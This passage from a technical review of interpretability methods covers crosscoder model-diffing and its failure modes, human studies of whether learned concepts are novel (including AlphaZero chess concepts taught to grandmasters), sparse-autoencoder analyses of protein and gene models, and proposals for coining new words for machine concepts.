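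### Latent scaling

To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues ignore its base direction and look for its chat direction in the base model's activations. They find the factor β_base that minimises

Σ ‖β z d_chat − x_base‖²

where the sum runs over tokens. If d_chat has length 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

β_base = Σ z(d_chat · x_base) / Σ z²

The same formula with x_chat gives β_chat, and the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat compares the two models. A ratio near 0 suggests the concept is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 suggests both models have it equally.

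Suppose a crosscoder learns a latent for apologies that shift the blame to the listener, and the latent's base direction has zero length. The latent is active on three tokens. The last three columns show the base activation's component along the latent's chat direction, the part of that component that the other latents reconstruct, and the part left in the error.

| Token | Latent's activity | Chat activation | Base activation | Rebuilt by other latents | Left in the error |
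|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.25 |

The squared activities add up to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. For the chat model, multiplying each activity by the chat activation also gives a total of 9, so β_chat is 1. For the base model, the total is 3.6 + 0.4 + 3.2 = 7.2, so β_base is 0.8. ν is also 0.8, which means the base model has most of the supposedly new concept.

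To find which fault is responsible, the researchers repeat the fit on two other targets. The first is each model's reconstruction. In the example, the base total is 3.2 + 0.4 + 2.7 = 6.3, which gives a factor of 0.7. The second is the error, which is what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of every latent except the one being tested. The base total is then 0.4 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.9, which gives a factor of 0.1. They don't subtract the tested latent's own contribution because, if it fits the chat model well, that would leave little of it in the chat error. If both chat factors are 1, the reconstruction ratio is 0.7 and the error ratio is 0.1. This is decoupling, since other latents rebuild the concept in the base model. If the two ratios were swapped, it would be complete shrinkage.

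Intermediate ratios are harder to interpret. Suppose both models represent apologies in general, along a direction whose cosine similarity to the latent's direction is 0.6, and only the chat model adds a blame-shifting component. If the apology and blame-shifting components each have a strength of 1, β_base is 0.6, β_chat is 1.6 and ν is 0.375, even though the blame-shifting component is new. Minder and colleagues therefore compared the chat-only latents with shared ones to see what ratios to expect.

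### What remained of the 3,176 latents

Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 failed, with ratios above the lenient cutoff of 0.6. Only 201 had ratios below 0.4, and 13 were below 0.2.

The team then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK in place of the L1 penalty. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so it doesn't push weak base directions to zero. It also caps the number of active latents. A decoupled pair uses two of those places and a shared latent uses one, so the two options are no longer tied. The team ran the same comparison on four more pairs of models. In two of them, the further training was on medical text or reasoning instead of chat.

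| Comparison | Fine-tuned-only latents with L1 | Failed | Fine-tuned-only latents with BatchTopK | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence of accuracy, because BatchTopK flagged nothing there that could fail. The relative norm also missed some latents worth examining. The medical crosscoder had 55 latents with ratios below 0.4, and the Gemma chat crosscoder had 979, far more than the 134 that the relative norm flagged.

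Minder and colleagues next tested whether the latents account for differences in behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat contributions of a set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

x′ = x_base + Σ zⱼ dⱼ,chat

They compared the predictions with the chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. If the base activation already contains a concept, this procedure adds it a second time, so a latent wrongly labeled chat-only should improve the match only slightly or even worsen it.

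For each crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms and compared the top half with the bottom half. Near the start of a response, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap between the two models and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that closed nearly as much of the gap as the top BatchTopK half. This is strong evidence that the scaling ratios measure something the relative norm missed, although a test on 1,588 latents at once provides little evidence about any single one.

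Both crosscoders left a lot unexplained. Over full responses, all the latents together closed 59% of the gap, but the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A new concept could easily be in that unreconstructed part.

### Which concepts survived

The surviving BatchTopK latents were mostly easy to interpret. One responds to false information. Its activity is 48 on a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero on a statement that it is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions, with an activity of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" A third responds when the model lacks access to the answer, so it is active on a question about the current gold price but not on one about what determines the price.

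Several latents distinguish kinds of refusal. One is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. The researchers steered the chat model with each of these two latents on the question "How do I make cheese?" The first led the model to refuse because of the equipment and safety precautions required. The second led it to object to stereotypes, but only at five times the latent's normal maximum activation. In both cases the model then discussed cheese-making.

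About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Replacing the base activations with chat activations on those tokens alone brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as using the most chat-specific half of the latents did.

A concept that "survived" can still have some trace in the base model. The reconstruction ratio is 0.22 for the bomb-making latent, 0.33 for false information and 0.43 for personal questions, one of the highest of all 134. Minder and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts.

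### What later work extends and disputes

Other comparisons have since used BatchTopK. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses it because L1 can make shared latents look model-specific, though the paper still assigns latents to models by the lengths of their directions.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Training favors a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because the shared latent reduces the total error more. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated contexts. Experiments with planted concepts suggested that competition for space was the cause, so a rare new concept may not get its own latent.

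Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested this on ten models, each fine-tuned to show a known change, such as a false belief about baking. BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the change in at most five of them. Delta-Crosscoder, which reserves latents for the difference between the two models' activations, found one in all ten. It also raised no false alarm when the two models were identical. One model's share of the total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every latent that could have differed. But that is an easy test, because identical models have no differences to misread. A harder test would compare the base model with a copy trained further on ordinary text.

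*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* instead makes some latents exclusive to one model by fixing their direction in the other at zero. Their relative norm is 0 or 1 by design, so it isn't evidence of anything. In tests with planted concepts, this method found more of the truly exclusive ones but usually produced more false positives. The paper therefore also translates a latent's direction into the other model with a separately fitted linear map and checks whether steering has the same effect there. Even if it doesn't, the paper claims only that the other model lacks that representation, not that it lacks the concept.

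Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, question whether crosscoders are needed. They trained an ordinary SAE on the chat activation minus the base activation. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The SAE therefore describes what changed better, but it doesn't show that a concept is new, because using an old concept in a new context also changes the activations.

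Kassem and colleagues investigated that ambiguity by steering the base model with latents found after fine-tuning. The base model correctly answered that professional bakers don't recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but gave the opposite answer when they added the latent's direction. For a similar latent linked to harmful advice, they conclude that the base model already had the capability but didn't normally use it. Steering alone can't establish that, but latent scaling can provide the missing evidence by measuring whether the base model produces the direction on ordinary text. If the base model responds to the direction but doesn't produce it, further training may mainly have taught the model when to produce it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses this distinction in its method, dividing what reasoning models learn into behaviours that steering can already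 produce in the base model and a classifier that determines when to trigger each one.

### Which tests would have caught the error

Changing the method would have caught the error, since most of the false latents disappeared when BatchTopK replaced L1. Latent scaling, which searches the base model for each candidate, would also have caught it. For Gemma, latent scaling took about six hours per crosscoder on one high-end processor.

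Retraining with another seed probably would not have revealed most of the problem. Complete shrinkage gives the lowest loss, so every well-trained run should show it. Minder and colleagues found the same faults in a separately trained L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Decoupling might vary between seeds when the two arrangements give equal loss, but not reliably.

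Tests with planted concepts could have supported or contradicted the original reading, depending on which concepts were planted. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues first planted concepts that were either shared by both models or exclusive to one. The crosscoder produced the three groups seen in real models, which would have seemed to confirm the original reading. They then planted concepts that both models had but often used on different inputs. The crosscoder represented these as exclusive, which would have exposed the error.

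In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two faults had clearly lower automated interpretability scores than the others, which would have been a warning sign. But a latent can have a precise description and still be wrongly labeled chat-only, because the description covers the texts that activate it, not the base model.

Intervening on the chat model alone would not have revealed decoupling. A decoupled latent's direction can represent a concept that the chat model uses, so removing the latent or steering with it may have exactly the predicted effect. The structure claim and the use claim would then both be true of the chat model, and only the claim that chat training introduced the concept would be false.

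A latent may still come from the chat text used to train the dictionary rather than from the chat model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control for this, in which researchers train an SAE on the base model, then continue training it in three stages. They first use the base model with the fine-tuning text, then the fine-tuned model with the base model's text, and finally the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning text. Only latents that appear only in the last stage are likely to come from fine-tuning.

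## Testing with people whether the concept is understandable and new

An unnamed concept has to be new to people, whereas the latents in the chat comparison only had to be new to the model. No measurement of the model can show whether people already have the concept, so researchers have to test people directly or check what people have already recorded.

Tests with people can also show whether an explanation helps them, which its designers can easily misjudge. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that heat maps of the image regions a model attends to helped users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

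### Why recognition favours familiar concepts

Many human studies test whether people recognise a concept, and people mostly recognise what they already know. Suppose 200 latents consist of 80 familiar concepts, 10 unfamiliar ones and 110 artifacts. If people recognise 90% of the familiar concepts, 20% of the unfamiliar ones and 10% of the artifacts, then 72 familiar concepts, 2 unfamiliar ones and 11 artifacts pass. The test removes most of the artifacts, but it also removes eight of the ten unfamiliar concepts, which the researcher was looking for.

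The problem is worst in fields where nobody has a list of the concepts to expect. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* applies a decomposition method to models of cell microscopy images and points out that people have little prior knowledge of which high-level concepts should arise there. If a biologist sees no pattern in the images that most strongly activate a latent, the latent may be noise, or it may represent something biologists haven't noticed.

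### Picking the intruder

In an intruder test, people see several examples that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and try to pick the odd one out. They don't have to name what the others share, so the test can work for a concept that has no name.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this test on ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts per task without concept labels. Each question had four texts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Over seven tasks, such as rating beer reviews and sorting news, people found the intruder in 70 to 90% of questions. For three other methods of finding concepts, the ranges were 63 to 85%, 43 to 85% and 35 to 75%.

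ECO-Concept had an advantage because its training rewards concepts that a language model can describe. GPT-4o writes a description of each concept from its top texts, and a smaller model uses the description to highlight the matching words in new texts. Training then reduces the difference between those highlights and the concept's actual activity. If GPT-4o identifies no meaning in a concept, training pushes its activity towards zero. This helps make a classifier readable, but it could remove the concepts that have no name yet.

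For a single candidate, a researcher can work out how many correct answers would be convincing. With 20 independent questions and four texts in each, guessing gives five correct answers on average and at least nine about 4% of the time. But people can beat chance without recognizing the concept. If three texts are blame-shifting apologies and the fourth is a recipe, anyone can pick the recipe. The intruder should be a near-miss, such as "I'm sorry, you were right". The researcher should also run the test on random directions, as in the BERT study.

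### Naming a concept independently

A naming study asks people to come up with the concept themselves, so a fluent description can't influence them. The most careful recent example comes from Guide Labs, where Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a library of about 33,700 concepts called Atlas, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A language model wrote free-form tags for millions of texts, a clustering algorithm grouped the tags, and a language model named each group. The naming model could give a plausible name to a group that no person would see as a concept.

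The researchers summarised each concept by its *lifted words*, which are unusually common in texts about it:

lift = share of the concept's texts that contain the word / share of all texts that contain it

A word that appears in 2% of a concept's texts and 0.01% of all texts has a lift of 200. In the first phase, nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a concept. The average rating was 3.52. People gave 55% of the lists a rating of at least 4 and 17% a rating of 2 or less.

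In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from and never rated names they had proposed themselves.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas name, written by a language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Name written by a person in the first phase | 3.50 | 402 |
| Name of another concept with a similar label | 2.72 | 205 |
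| Name of a neighbouring concept in the subject taxonomy | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 | 8 |

The wrong names are the most useful part of the design because they show whether any related phrase would also score around 3.98. The closest one scored 1.26 points lower. In paired comparisons, the Atlas name beat a human name with a probability of 0.62.

This is good evidence that the names fit the groups, but we can infer little from it about SAE latents, because the Atlas concepts came from tags instead of a model's activations. Every group started out as ordinary phrases, so it was bound to be close to something people could already say. The 17% of ratings that were "incoherent" are also ambiguous, since people could give an unfamiliar concept the same rating as noise.

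Naming would be more useful for an unnamed candidate if the test scored how people sort texts instead of the names they give. One group describes what a latent's texts have in common, and a second group uses the descriptions to sort new texts. This way, a concept that people can see but have no word for still counts. One person might describe the blame-shifting apologies as "sorry, but it's your problem" and another as "polite on the surface only". The descriptions share no important words, but if both lead to the same sorting, the two people probably noticed the same thing.

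### Predicting what the model will do

In a prediction test, people use an explanation to make predictions. The automated interpretability score works the same way, except that a language model makes the predictions. Sun and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's output, with and without an explanation, on the two tasks that people found hardest.

| Explanation | Beer reviews: correct | Confidence (average rating) | News: correct | Confidence (average rating) |
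|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

The first row is essential because people could predict 81% of the beer results just by reading the review, so an explanation that brought them to 83% added almost nothing. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On beer reviews, people were most confident and least accurate when they had no explanation.

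But Sun and colleagues showed people explanations of the outputs they had to predict. An explanation that highlights "stale" and "undrinkable" can reveal a bad rating even to people who don't understand the concept. A stricter test would let people study the concept on some texts and then predict its activity on new ones without further help. That removes most of the bias towards familiar concepts, because people can learn an unfamiliar pattern first.

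### Finding chess concepts that grandmasters lack

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that its network had nevertheless learned many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have. Like an SAE, their method works without concept labels.

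To decide which layers to search, the team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each layer. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The board inputs covered almost the same number, 728 and 730, so AlphaZero's games weren't simply more varied. The team searched these two layers.

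They also wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, so they compared two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, and kept positions where the two chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% on average against the weaker one.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and some that it judged worse. They then looked for a vector v that separates them:

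minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation *t* moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse one. For plans that *prevent* something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the left side has to exceed the right by a margin.

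Suppose the margin is 1, and the differences between preferred and worse activations at two steps are (1, 0.5) and (2, −1). The vector (1, 0) has dot products of 1 and 2 with these differences, so it meets the margin at both steps. Its absolute values sum to 1, the smallest sum possible under both conditions. It separates the preferred plan from the worse one by the higher first number and gives the second no weight.

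Finding such a vector is almost no evidence of a concept, because a vector in layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, and if there are far fewer conditions than that, some vector will nearly always satisfy them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to just one position, so the evidence has to come from their later steps.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

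The researchers collected other positions that met the same conditions for a given vector, and called them prototypes. They then looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept, to use as a student. They chose the latest one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, and dropped the 97.6% of concepts for which they found no suitable student. They trained the student to copy the final version's choices on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. They trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

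In the examples shown, students improved much more when they trained on prototypes than on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played the concept's positions as well as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But training on prototypes also improved play on *random* positions more than training on random positions did, so part of the benefit may be that prototypes are good training material in general. The gain that matters for a concept is how much more students improve on its positions than on random ones.

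The last filter compares each vector with human games. The researchers found the main directions in the activations from human games and in those from AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild the vector from the same number of directions in each set:

novelty score = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions

If a vector has length 1 and the human directions account for 60% of its squared length while AlphaZero's account for 70%, the score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A vector passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both filters.

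The novelty filter looks like the weaker of the two because it accepts any consistent advantage, however small, and the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which favors AlphaZero's directions. A researcher could measure this bias by fitting familiar concepts to the same games and counting how many pass as new. Even a perfect score would show only that the concept is missing from a sample of human games, and grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely get to play.

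### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, who had all won a world title of some kind, took part. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

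| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work four moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared a pawn advance in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

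*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, also describes a concept that didn't transfer, which involved playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before training but rejected its move in a later one because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the improvement highly significant. That standard error looks too low. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 can't have a standard error below about 0.32, so the average would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of 7. The 13 results also come from only four people, so they aren't independent.

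A bigger weakness is that the design has no control group, since all four players studied AlphaZero's solutions. Chance differences in difficulty could explain some of the improvement, because the team split the puzzles at random, with only four per concept in each phase. The players may also have just learned to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas.

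The scoring may also have missed some learning. According to the preprint, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

A better design would teach each player one concept and test them on two. If a player studies concept A and improves equally on A and an unstudied concept B, the training taught a general habit. With enough concepts and players, every concept could be taught to some players and serve as the control for others. The same design would work for a language model's latent, with ordinary readers learning to sort texts. Other readers could study texts chosen using a random direction, to show how much people improve when there is nothing to learn.

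### A new concept or a new mixture

Schut and colleagues say that their example combines elements players already know from other contexts, and that the new part was using them together in these positions. They count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge", so the example fits their definition. For a claim of a new concept, it matters whether the combination is a unit or several known ideas that happen to apply at once.

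They tried to interpret the concept by linking its vector to the vectors of familiar concepts, and the strongest links were to space and recapturing pieces. A researcher can also try to split the candidate's direction into the directions of known concepts, as the second SAE did with the Einstein latent. If a large part is left over, it may contain something new, a known concept the researcher didn't include, or noise.

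The model's behaviour provides another clue. Suppose the log-odds that a language model predicts an annoyed reply are −3.0 for a neutral message. An ordinary apology raises them by 0.2, and shifting the blame without apologising raises them by 1.0. If the effects add up, the log-odds for a blame-shifting apology should be −1.8. If they are 0 instead, the combination has an effect beyond the separate effects of its parts. Researchers should also test other pairs of concepts for comparison, because networks are nonlinear and some departure from a simple sum is normal.

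Teaching a concept to two groups of people and testing them on new puzzles can help show whether the concept is new. One group gets a written explanation in familiar terms, such as "provoke a weakness before you choose the bishop's final square", and the other gets only examples. If the group with the explanation does just as well, people already had the ideas and only needed to be told how to combine them. If the group with the examples does much better, the explanation is missing something, although it may just be badly written.

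A combination of older ideas can still be a discovery, and many ordinary words, such as "non-apology", stand for such combinations. But the researcher shouldn't report a combination as a new basic unit when the model and people can both handle it as separate parts.

### When science already has the answer

In biology, independent records can sometimes confirm what a latent detects. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They compared the latents with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched an annotation with an F1 above 0.5 on held-out proteins, while no layer had more than 46 neurons that did. After the researchers shuffled the model's weights, no latents matched the biological annotations, though hundreds still responded to individual amino acids.

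A database label can cover much more of a protein than a latent is active on. One latent was active on two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain tested, but these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall per amino acid was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1.

The most interesting cases were apparent mistakes. Latent 939 responds to one position in a known pattern called the Nudix box. It was strongly active on a protein with no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for that protein. InterPro annotations also supported a second latent that had seemed wrong about a different kind of domain. A third latent suggested binding sites that no annotation records, and Simon and Zou say these still need validation.

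The InterPro matches are good evidence that the latents detect something beyond the labels used to interpret them. They don't show a new concept, since biologists already knew about Nudix boxes, and InterPro confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the protein. Latents without a match are better candidates for novelty, and there are many of them, since Swiss-Prot concepts covered less than 20% of the latents in any layer. But you would equally expect an artifact to have no match in a database.

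Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, tested SAE latents against 270 experimentally verified protein motifs. Their SAE encourages latents to stay active over neighbouring amino acids. For each motif, they found the latent that best separated the motif from the rest of the protein. The median AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard SAE. Choosing the best of 40,960 latents raises both numbers, but the advantage is the same for the two methods.

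One latent matched 17 motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. Someone who checked it against only one motif could easily have given it far too specific a name. Another 6,421 or so latents were active over short stretches typical of motifs, while the main motif database has only about 350 entries. Some of these latents could be candidates for new motifs, but they also include ones with simple patterns, such as repeats of a single amino acid.

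Hou and colleagues also used measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains. They used 70% of the domains to select 1,404 latents and tested them on the rest. Predictions using only these latents had a median rank correlation of 0.61 with the measurements, compared with about 0.43 for the original model. This supports the link between the latents as a group and stability. The team evaluated its redesigned proteins only by computer, not in a laboratory.

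A later test of one latent shows why confirmation needs fresh data. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE for a model of DNA sequences, and one of its latents became known as a detector of prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that latent on many genomes and found that it marked prophages cleanly in some but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier that used the same model. That score is impressive for a latent found without labels, but the early examples made the latent look more reliable than it is.

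Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied two models of gene activity in single cells. Many latents matched known biology. Kendiukhov then compared the latents with experiments that used CRISPR interference to turn down chosen genes, some of which were transcription factors, which control other genes. If the latents represented that control, turning down a factor should have specifically affected latents related to its targets. This happened for only 3 of 48 factors. Genes that are active together can produce a readable latent even when the model hasn't learned which gene controls which.

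None of these studies used an unnamed latent to predict an unknown biological fact and then confirmed the prediction with a new experiment. Doing so would give much stronger evidence of a new concept than a database match, because the answer could not have come from the latent's description or from existing knowledge.

### Giving a machine's concept its own word

A familiar name can hide the difference between a model's concept and a person's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, therefore propose coining new words. They discuss a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and named for sentiment. Calling its concept "sentiment as the machine means it" would remind people that it may differ from ordinary sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

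Hewitt and colleagues partly accept that existing words are enough, since a long description can explain anything, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine. People who have the word "house" can easily make "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful new word also needs the right level of detail, so that it applies in many situations without being too general to be informative.

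They tested the idea by adding a new word to Gemma's vocabulary as a token. A token enters the model as a list of numbers, and they trained the new token's list while keeping the rest of the model frozen. Each training example was a prompt containing the new word, paired with a preferred and a rejected response. Through training, the word takes on whatever meaning makes the preferred responses more likely.

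Two of their words expressed human wishes. One made the model follow length instructions much more often, and the other made its answers more varied. To test the second, they had the model guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Ordinary Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance of finding it even after 100 tries. The new word greatly improved its chances.

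The researchers intended a third word to describe responses that Gemma rates highly. For each prompt, Gemma wrote several responses and scored them, and the researchers used the highest-scoring one as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. After training, they used the new word to ask for responses that were "extremely" good or "extremely not" good. Gemma scored 50 responses of each kind, giving the first kind an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. The word hadn't appeared with "not" in training, so it seems to combine with ordinary language to some extent.

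The comparison leaves out the ordinary word "good". If "good" produced the same scores, the new word would have captured nothing more. Training also makes it hard to know where a word's meaning came from. Training a word to produce long answers shows that the model can write them, but not that it already had a concept of length matching the word.

Hewitt and colleagues trained their words on preferences, but a researcher could similarly train a word for an SAE latent by treating responses that activate the latent strongly as preferred and similar responses that don't as rejected. A word for the blame-shifting apologies should then work in prompts unlike those used in training, such as a request for a letter that is "not at all" like this. Readers who have studied a few examples should be able to tell which letters the model wrote with the word.

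The researcher should then replace the word with a short English phrase, such as "an apology that blames the other person". If the model and the readers do just as well with the phrase, the concept didn't need a new word. If they do clearly worse with every phrase that people try, it is much easier to believe that the concept is new.
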